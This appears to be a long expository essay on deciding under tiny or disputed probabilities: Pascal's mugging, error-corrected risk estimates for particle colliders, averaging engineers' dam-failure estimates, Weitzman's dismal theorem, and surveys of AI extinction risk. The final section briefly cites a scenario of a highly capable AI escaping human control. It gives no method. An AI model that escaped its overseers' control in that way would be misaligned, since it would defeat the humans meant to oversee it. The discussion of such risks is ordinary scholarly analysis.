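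Suppose Pascal values his wallet at one day of happy life and estimates that each mugger's offer is worth 1.5 days in expectation. If he has guessed the higher chance, the offer is really worth only 0.75 days, and he should plan to refuse it. If he has guessed the lower chance, the mugger has to promise 150 quintillion days for the offer to seem worth 1.5, and at the average chance that promise is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore pay only the muggers who strike him as less honest.

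This is bizarre advice, but it follows from the same reasoning as Karnofsky's adjustment, which is that a surprisingly high or low estimate is probably too extreme. The correction also has a limit. Bostrom's mugger made an offer worth 100 days in expectation. Even if correcting Pascal's estimate reduced that to about 50 days, he would still pay.

Russell and Karnofsky get different results because they correct different things. Pascal corrects the probability that the mugger is honest and takes the promised number of days as given. Karnofsky's prior covers the value of the whole action, so the size of the promise is a reason to doubt it. Karnofsky's approach protects better against someone who can promise anything he likes. For a risk with a fixed loss, such as the failure of a dam, the probability is the main thing to correct.

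### Risks too small to believe

Experts sometimes report that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that readers shouldn't adopt such a figure as their own. The figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

The correction works like the one for the doubtful estimate of cancer risk. If X is the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, then

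P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = (1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 10,000 × 1 in 1,000),

or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

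The second part of the sum is a floor, because P(X) can't be lower than it, whatever figure the experts report. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the results are:

| Risk that the experts report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10 million |
| zero | 1 in 10 million |

The correction therefore matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are very high. If engineers reported a one in a billion chance that a dam would fail, the corrected risk would still be far below the 0.4% threshold for the repair. But for a disaster that could kill everyone, a risk of one in ten million means 800 expected deaths.

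Ord and his co-authors give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious mistakes is probably higher. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction to *The Optimizer’s Curse* that a simulation error had made one set of numbers wrong, although the general pattern held.

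A model, or the theory behind it, can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot.

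These examples show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. They provide much less evidence about the other number in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean the activity is dangerous.

### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and his co-authors apply their formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that might convert all ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter.

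Physicists' best-known reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing collisions at even higher energies for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One analysis, which became part of the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, used this evidence to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 in a billion per year. But its argument had about thirty steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The total risk would then stay within 2 in a billion only if the chance of disaster after an error were lower than one in a million.

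The argument did have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had happened to survive. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, but such a flaw doesn't necessarily mean there is a danger.

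The argument that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless was better protected against mistakes, because the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave it three layers. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped similar ones created by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. If each layer independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The layers share some physics, so the true figure would be higher.

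*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference, though he and Giddings did not publish a probability. Such a number can describe the risk only if the physics is right. No one can be sure enough of a chain of scientific reasoning to say that the chance of a mistake adds less than 10^-40 to the risk.

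It is harder to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Ord and his co-authors suppose that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

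That conclusion depends heavily on a number nobody knows. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths would fall to 65, well within the limit. A low figure has some support, because the evidence from cosmic rays would still hold despite many possible mistakes in the detailed calculations. But Ord and his co-authors were right to ask for an explicit defence of that figure. The collider has since run without disaster but, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave, this tells us little about the risk.

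In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent returns to the early strangelet assessments, which he had criticised. Some colleagues resisted even the point that people should weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. An upper limit of 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If future generations count, Kent puts the figure very roughly at 10 trillion. These are the largest expected losses that the limit permits, not estimates of the actual loss. They show that the assessment had not established that the collider was safe enough, not that the collider was dangerous.

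Kent doesn't want every new hypothesis about disaster to paralyse research. Because of Pascal's mugging, he says people need a reliable lower limit on the probability before they act on an enormous expected loss, and should look for other hypotheses with equally large products of probability and impact.

Kent applies this to a proposal of his own. Physics beyond quantum theory might make computers far more powerful, and he thinks it would be better for humans to discover it while they can still guide the development of AI. He gives one route to such physics a 1% chance of having this effect in the medium term. He says research would be justified even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high, unless the mugging problem requires a very large discount. Someone applying the thousandfold test would ask what probability would change his mind. That depends on several questions Kent admits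 he can't yet answer, such as how much more likely a good future would be if humans made the discovery first.

### Whether the correction helps the mugger

If people can never trust a very small probability, the mugger seems to have a new argument. Pascal gave him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, but Pascal's reasons for that figure might be flawed. With the same two numbers as in the example of the experts' report, the chance rises to 1 in 10 million, and the offer's expected value rises to 100 billion days.

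Ord and his co-authors also consider whether the correction would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that it wouldn't, because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The collider is different because physicists had described particular ways in which running it might cause a disaster, and leaving it off would not cause the same disaster.

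The mugger's offer is more like the pencil. A mistake in Pascal's reasoning would be as much reason to believe in beings who reward people for refusing muggers as to believe this mugger, so the 1 in 10,000 chance has no basis here.

Karnofsky raised a related complaint in the comments on GiveWell's post. Ord and his co-authors allow for a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and find that the remaining 10% still raises a tiny risk considerably. Karnofsky thought this resembled the reasoning of the donor who gives an estimate a 99.99% chance of being worthless and acts on it anyway. Ord replied that the method is consistent with Bayesian probability, but that a normal or log-normal prior (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) is wrong for such cases.

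Ord's reply is convincing for colliders. A safety argument may fail completely instead of being slightly inaccurate, and doubting the argument doesn't increase the possible loss. The number of present lives at stake is the Earth's population, so a minimum probability of disaster gives a definite expected loss to compare with the value of the experiment. Karnofsky's complaint is more serious in the mugger's case. If the minimum probability stays fixed, the mugger can make the expected gain as large as he likes by raising his promise. Anyone who applies the correction to him must therefore let the chance of success given a flaw fall as the promise grows.

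## Deciding when the probabilities are unresolved

Correcting probability estimates for error rarely produces a single figure. After engineers have allowed for old records, flawed models and the usual condition of similar dams, they may still disagree about how likely a dam is to fail, and the owner has to decide whether to repair it anyway.

The engineers who disagreed about the $2 million repair could still support it, because even their lowest estimate was above the threshold. The same test can rule out a precaution. The gain, rpL − C, rises with p, so a precaution that isn't worth its cost at the highest credible probability isn't worth it at any lower one.

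The decision theory paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives a general version of this range test. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in a set. Anyone who accepts the set then has a reason to accept the choice.

The test is only as reliable as the range of probabilities it uses. Engineers who all learned from the same textbook may give a narrow range of estimates that are all wrong, and one person with an unfounded estimate can widen the range until it includes any threshold. The range should therefore be based on the evidence rather than on a poll of opinions.

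Suppose a larger repair to a dam would cost $15 million and halve the risk of a $1 billion failure. The expected savings exceed the cost if the chance of failure over the next ten years is above 3%. Three equally qualified engineers put that chance at 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

| Estimate | Expected loss the repair removes | Gain after paying for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | −$14.5 million |
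| 1% | $5 million | −$10 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $85 million |

The range extends both above and below the threshold, so the test can't settle whether to make the large repair. It might still settle whether to take a cheaper precaution. A $200,000 drain that removed a quarter of the risk would have a threshold of 0.08%, low enough that all three engineers should support it. But the owner still has to accept or refuse the large repair, and needs another rule to decide.

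### Averaging the estimates

An obvious rule is to average the estimates. Their arithmetic mean, the sum divided by three, is about 7%, which favours the repair. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 1.3%, which doesn't. (Forecasters usually take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, but here that also gives about 1.3%.)

The case for the arithmetic mean is clearest if exactly one engineer is right and the owner has no idea which. The repair then has a one in three chance of gaining $85 million, and equal chances of losing $14.5 million and $10 million. On average it gains about $20 million, the same as at a probability of 7%. An owner who used the geometric mean would turn the repair down. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, considers two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean, which the essay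 recommends, is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low estimates. If the least worried engineer said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.13%, while the arithmetic mean would still be about 7%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the others said. This is a serious fault when a tiny reported risk may rest on a mistaken safety argument.

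The argument for the geometric mean is that people tend to misjudge small probabilities by a multiple. If the true chance is 1% and two engineers are each wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they will estimate 0.1% and 10%. The geometric mean is 1%, but the arithmetic mean is about 5%. In the example with three engineers, the 20% estimate accounts for 95% of the arithmetic mean. If that engineer had misplaced a decimal point and meant 2%, the arithmetic mean would be 1%. Geometric averages of odds have also been more accurate than averages of probabilities in large comparisons of past forecasts, although accuracy on everyday questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare disasters.

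The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the owner averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a survey finds a crack that is five times as likely in a dam that will fail as in one that won't. Each engineer should multiply their odds by five, which also multiplies the geometric mean by five. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, averaging first and then updating gives 27%, while updating first gives 20%.

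A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain this difference. The most worried engineer thought such a crack more likely than the others did, so finding one is a reason to trust that engineer more. Once the owner changes the weights accordingly, both orders give 27%.

The better average therefore depends on why the engineers disagree. If they rely on different theories about the rock under the dam, and only one can be right, the owner should use the arithmetic mean. If they have read the same instruments and differ only in judgement, the geometric mean is more reasonable. Real disagreements often have both causes.

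An owner who can't tell can ask how likely the worried engineer is to be right. If the other two engineers share the remaining weight equally, the arithmetic mean reaches 3% once the worried engineer has about a 13% chance of being right. The owner then only has to judge whether the chance is above 13%, without choosing between a third and a half, and can look into the engineer's methods and past forecasts to do so.

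### Choosing by the worst estimate

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, analyse a rule that needs no average. For each option f, the chooser works out the expected utility under every probability distribution P in a set C and keeps the lowest result:

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

The chooser then takes the option with the highest J. This is maximin expected utility. If utility is simply money, the three estimates give these expected values in millions of dollars:

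| Option | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 20% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −1 | −10 | −200 | −200 |
| Repair | −15.5 | −20 | −115 | −115 |

The repair has the better minimum, so the rule recommends it. A rule that looked only at the worst possible *outcome* would reject the repair, because the dam might still fail and the owner would then lose $1.015 billion instead of $1 billion. The same reasoning would rule out paying for any imperfect precaution.

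Maximin expected utility fits people who dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the dam fails and another pays $100 if it doesn't. Valued at its own worst-case probability, the first is worth 10 cents and the second $80. Holding both guarantees $100, which is $19.90 more than the sum of their separate values. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume this preference for hedging, which they call uncertainty aversion. They also assume that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed result, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

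Maximin never contradicts the range test, because an option that is at least as good under every distribution also has at least as high a minimum across them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two and calls the choices maximin recommends "subjectively rational".

The usual objection is that the most pessimistic estimate alone determines the decision. If the other two engineers said one in a billion, and fifty colleagues agreed with them, the rule would still recommend the repair because of the engineer who said 20%. Anyone who wants a precaution taken only needs to get one alarming estimate into the set.

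Opponents of the precaution can do the same. Suppose a fourth engineer warns that drilling for the repair might weaken the dam and raise its chance of failure to 30%. The repair's lowest expected value becomes −$315 million, and under the rule, the owner should now leave the dam alone. The rule's defenders can answer, as Hopster does about worst cases, that only well-supported estimates should count. The rule makes most sense when every estimate has good evidence behind it and the owner could not recover from the loss. It is a poor reason to spend $15 million if the case for the repair depends on one engineer's doubtful model.

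### The value of waiting

The owner might also wait for more information, as in the marsh example. Suppose a $1 million inspection would show which of the three engineers is right. An owner who trusts them equally expects to gain about $20 million by repairing the dam now. If the owner inspects first and repairs only if the chance of failure is 20%, the expected gain is a third of $85 million, minus the $1 million fee, or about $27 million. The inspection is worth up to about $8 million because it may save the cost of an unnecessary repair.

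A more sceptical owner, who gives the worried engineer only a 5% chance of being right, wouldn't pay for the repair now. But the inspection has a 5% chance of revealing that an $85 million gain is available. That chance is worth $4.25 million, so this owner should pay for the inspection too. If all the credible estimates had been above 3%, the inspection would have been worthless for this decision, because no result could change it.

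Waiting is also risky, because the dam might fail in the meantime. If the worried engineer is right and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, each year of delay gives up about $10 million of protection. For an owner who trusts the three engineers equally, a one-year inspection is still better than an immediate repair, but an inspection that takes much more than two years is not.

The case for waiting is weaker when the harm is irreversible and stronger when the precaution is. Finding the fault after the valley has flooded won't undo the damage, but the owner can't get back the $15 million spent on a repair either. If the builders would refund an unnecessary repair, the owner could start at once and inspect later.

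The economist Martin Weitzman notes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that letting greenhouse gases accumulate may turn out to be a hugely expensive mistake that nobody can reverse. Massive investments in carbon-free technology may also turn out to be such a mistake, if they prove partly unnecessary. Climate disasters develop slowly, which gives people time to learn, but the climate also takes centuries to respond fully to emissions.

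For Weitzman, this makes "wait and see" a poor plan. It would suit a pollutant like sulphur dioxide, which leaves the air soon after people stop emitting it. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, gives rough estimates of how much of an added amount of carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere:

| Time after emission | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% |
| 100 years | 35% |
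| 1,000 years | 20% |
| 10,000 years | 10% |

If scientists discovered in fifty years that the climate was more sensitive than they had thought, much of the carbon dioxide from today's emissions would still be in the atmosphere. Weitzman also wanted research into geoengineering, despite its possible side effects, so that people would have an emergency option if warming got out of control.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

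The dam's failure would cost a known $1 billion. For climate change, both the probability and the size of the loss are uncertain. Weitzman argued that this can make the usual calculation unusable, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman treats society as one consumer, whose consumption is 1 today and C in about two hundred years. Its utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk and a typical value is 2. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), so with η = 2 it is worth four times as much if C falls by half, and its value grows without limit as C approaches zero. If y is the natural logarithm of C, the present value of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

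β × the average of e^(−ηy),

where β is a discount for time.

If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the chance of a very low y falls faster than e^(−ηy) rises, so the average of e^(−ηy) is finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of an extreme result falls only as a power of its distance from the centre. More data raise that power, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite however much data economists have.

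Each entry in the table is the relative likelihood of a collapse multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption after it, with η = 2. Only the changes down each column matter.

| Consumption left | Bell curve | Fat tail, power of 10 | Fat tail, power of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.002 | 176 |
| 0.005% | almost zero | 0.05 | 485,000 |
| 0.0000002% | almost zero | 23,000 | 29 trillion |

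The numbers in the third column become large only when consumption is far below starvation level. Everyone would be dead long before consumption fell that low, so it is odd to let those numbers determine climate policy.

Weitzman therefore sets a minimum for consumption, below which society counts as dead. The minimum depends on λ, a measure of how much survival is worth. If λ is 100, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of destruction. With η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% when λ is 100. The expected loss is now finite, but by the theorem it grows without limit as λ does.

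Weitzman gives an example in which λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Ignoring discounting, society should be willing to pay 83% of its consumption to avoid it. In general, for a probability q and η = 2, the share is

qλ/(1 + qλ).

The share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000. Weitzman thinks 100 is a reasonable figure for one person's life but probably too low for civilisation, and nobody knows by how much.

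The example is a threshold argument as long as λ stays fixed. Cutting the probability a thousandfold lowers the payment from 83% of consumption to 0.5%. If λ has no upper limit, the expected loss has none either, and the threshold falls to zero. The argument then depends on the stakes alone, and no finite amount of evidence could change its conclusion, even though it starts from the reasonable admission that nobody knows the chance of extreme warming.

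Weitzman says the theorem does not mean that people should spend everything they have on the climate, and he estimates how likely extreme warming is. From 22 studies of how the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over the long run. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

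He also used evidence to compare climate change with other dangers. His 1% is about 10,000 times the chance that a giant asteroid will hit the Earth in the next two centuries. He worried less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless mutations, and few of them took over. These comparisons are the better part of his case, because he couldn't use the theorem alone to rank an asteroid below climate change if the expected loss from both were infinite.

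### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. He develops the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) by imagining an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny chances of destruction when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

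Fat tails alone don't produce an infinite result either. In Nordhaus's simplified model, probability falls as a power k of consumption itself, and the average value of an extra unit is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. To estimate k, he used data on economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of the overlapping ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the result to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally find.

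This is useful evidence about national disasters, but it doesn't refute Weitzman. In Weitzman's model the fat tail applies to the *logarithm* of consumption, which makes near-total collapse much more likely than in Nordhaus's version. Past declines can't show which version is right about a collapse worse than any on record. The countries in the sample could also trade with the rest of the world and ask it for help, which wouldn't be possible in a global catastrophe.

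Nordhaus also looks for a limit on warming. Antarctic ice cores record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Warming releases carbon dioxide as well as resulting from it, so the correlation between the two exaggerates the effect of the gas and can serve as an upper bound. Nordhaus suggests ruling out warming of more than about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. That would remove the infinity if damage at 12°C were also limited, but it would leave most of the range that worried Weitzman, who had put the chance of more than 10°C at 5%.

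The two also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies, for much the same reason that the dam owner had trouble averaging the three engineers' estimates. Weitzman took the temperature that had a 5% chance of being exceeded in each study and averaged the results. Nordhaus objected that this is wrong if the studies contain independent information about one quantity, because combining them should then narrow the uncertainty. Weitzman answered that most of the studies were better seen as different models, and that he would still be disturbed even if the correction lowered the probability from 5% to 2%.

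Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected damage would not affect which policy to choose.

Weitzman's main answer is that removing the infinity doesn't remove the problem. Economists can limit the damage, cut off the tail or change the utility function, but the result will be a large finite number that depends on exactly how they did it. There is little evidence to guide these choices. Suppose 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%. Under the standard formula for climate damage, 1 − 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ a constant, 20°C reduces consumption by 57%. Weitzman's preferred alternative, 1 − e^(−γT²), gives the same loss at 2.5°C but 73% at 20°C. Nobody has observed 20°C of warming, so there are no data for choosing between the formulas. Weitzman is right that the result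 depends heavily on such assumptions, but that is a reason to report results for several of them rather than to treat the loss as unlimited.

### Later assessments

*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) summarises two later criticisms of the theorem. Millner (2013) found that it fails in a model where people can reduce emissions, and under some other assumptions about risk aversion. Horowitz and Lange (2014) argued that people would change how much they save and invest, which would prevent the economy from collapsing.

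Anthoff and Tol then test the theorem on estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run each of three well-known climate-economy models 100,000 times with different assumptions and measure how quickly large estimates become rarer. If the chance of a value above x falls like 1/x^a and a is less than 1, the average is infinite.

In Nordhaus's DICE model, a was far above 1 in every case, and the PAGE model also had thin tails. In the FUND model, the result depended on how much people discount future welfare. With moderate risk aversion, one standard method gave an a of about 0.6 at a discount rate of 1% a year, which supports the theorem, and about 3.5 at 3%. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates and could not reject the theorem.

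These tests are more informative about the models than about the climate. PAGE has thin tails partly because its programmers gave each uncertain quantity a minimum and a maximum. Failing to reject the theorem also isn't evidence that the expected loss is infinite, since any finite set of estimates has a finite average.

The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that more tests of this kind won't settle the dispute, because Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities economists should count. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely a climate catastrophe is, but Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave catastrophe out of the calculation and Weitzman as a reason to include it. Dethier recommends comparing the policies that follow from each view.

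The evidence still matters because it has changed. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 5°C as the "very likely" upper limit for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, though Dethier notes that the panel had less confidence in this limit than in the lower one. Weitzman's estimate of a 5% chance of more than 7°C now looks too high. But leaving out catastrophe gives it a probability of zero, which the evidence doesn't support either.

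If we compare policies, as Dethier suggests, we can use the range test again. Suppose a climate policy costs 3% of consumption and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would end civilisation. Weitzman mentions that the United States spends about 3% of its national income on a clean environment. Using his formula with η = 2, and ignoring the policy's other benefits, the policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.3% when λ is 100, or 0.03% when λ is 1,000. Discounting future welfare by 1% a year for two centuries raises these thresholds about sevenfold, to 2.3% and 0.23%. People who put the probability above 2.3% can therefore support the policy without agreeing about λ or whether to discount future welfare. Someone who puts it at 0.1% has to address both questions, because the policy is then worth its cost only if λ is high and the discount rate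 is low.

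## A contested case: extinction risk from AI

Some researchers think artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, describes two ways this might happen. People could use AI to invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox, or an AI far more capable than any human could escape human control. Estimates of the probability, or p(doom), range from well under 1% to 99%. People make both arguments from high stakes in this dispute, occasionally in the same essay.

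### The charge that it is a Pascal's wager

A common complaint is that people who worry about AI multiply a tiny chance by an enormous loss, as Pascal did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that some people count extinction as an unfathomably large loss because it would prevent every human life that might follow. Anyone who reasons this way must always treat extinction as the top priority. The complaint is fair against such people, because a lower probability would never change their advice.

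*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* answers that people in the field don't argue this way. Its author asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them said one in a sextillion and argued that septillions of future people made up for the low odds. The author thinks the figures they gave are too high and would say perhaps 1%, which is still higher than engineers who develop batteries or malaria vaccines would estimate for the risk of extinction from their own work.

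This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that 10% is right. The people the author asked are also self-selected. As the author points out, people who look at the evidence and expect extinction take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who expect AI to automate some office work do something else.

The essay then slips into the other argument by claiming that uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct justifies heavy regulation, and that only technologies certain not to do so should go ahead freely. No technology meets that standard, since nobody can be *certain* that a malaria vaccine won't have some catastrophic effect. The author plainly considers that chance too small to matter, so the real argument depends on a threshold, and the essay needed only to say that 1% is above it.

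### What a vast future adds

The charge survives against claims that rest on a vast future population, which a high p(doom) makes less likely.

Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction, r, is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. If r is 1%, the average is 99. Suppose people eliminate the risk for this century but cannot change it for later ones. They are sure to survive this century and then have the same prospects as before, so the averages rise to five and 100. The gain is one century, however high the risk was.

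To gain millions of centuries, humanity must get through the present danger and then become almost perfectly safe for a very long time. Some economists whom Jones cites suggest that we live in a temporary "time of perils", advanced enough to face great risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. If they are right, the far future is a much stronger reason to act. But the time-of-perils claim needs its own evidence, and someone who answers doubts about it by pointing to the size of the future is raising the stakes as the mugger did.

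A threshold argument that counts only people now alive doesn't depend on any of this. Its weak points are the probability of extinction and what anyone could do to reduce it.

### What experts estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best forecasting exercise on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained and skilled in forecasting, spent months trying to change each other's minds. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), organisers asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question.

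Two recent studies cover disasters smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, assuming business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel of experts and superforecasters.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
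| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, top quarter above 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Over two years later | Much the same, no date | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
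| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| Forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters |

The last two rows are easy to misuse. An event that kills fifty people would count towards the 62%, so that figure is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

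The time limits also matter, because the tournament asked about the years up to 2100, while the question put to the researchers had no time limit. Individual estimates can be even harder to compare, as with the two mentioned in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

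Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. The Harvard audience's median was about ten times that of the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and its question also included the word "unimpeded", so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects a real change of opinion since 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about how far the field can go, and that small changes of wording can have large effects. In the 2023 survey, asking when AI would fully automate labour, instead of when it could do most jobs as well as a typical person, moved the median date by more than 69 years.

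Critics have also accused the survey's organisers of bias. The economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many questions took the point of view of people who expect doom. The survey's leader responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Better methods would make the survey a more accurate record of what researchers think, but wouldn't make the researchers better at predicting extinction.

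A large number of estimates can provide little evidence if they draw on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same question. These answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of human experts, so they are far from 241 independent judgements. The same is true to a lesser degree of researchers who have read the same essays and know each other's estimates.

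These figures show that many people who know the technology consider extinction a real possibility, which is a reason to look at their arguments. But the figures can't establish that the probability is 5%, or even that it is between 0.38% and 50%.

### Inferring safety from ignorance

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about the long-term effects of AI. He argues that no one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new, and that no one can foresee what AI will bring either. He therefore considers every particular future, including extinction, a "distant possibility". Cowen also distrusts long chains of argument about doom. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together, so people become more pessimistic the longer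 they discuss the future. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

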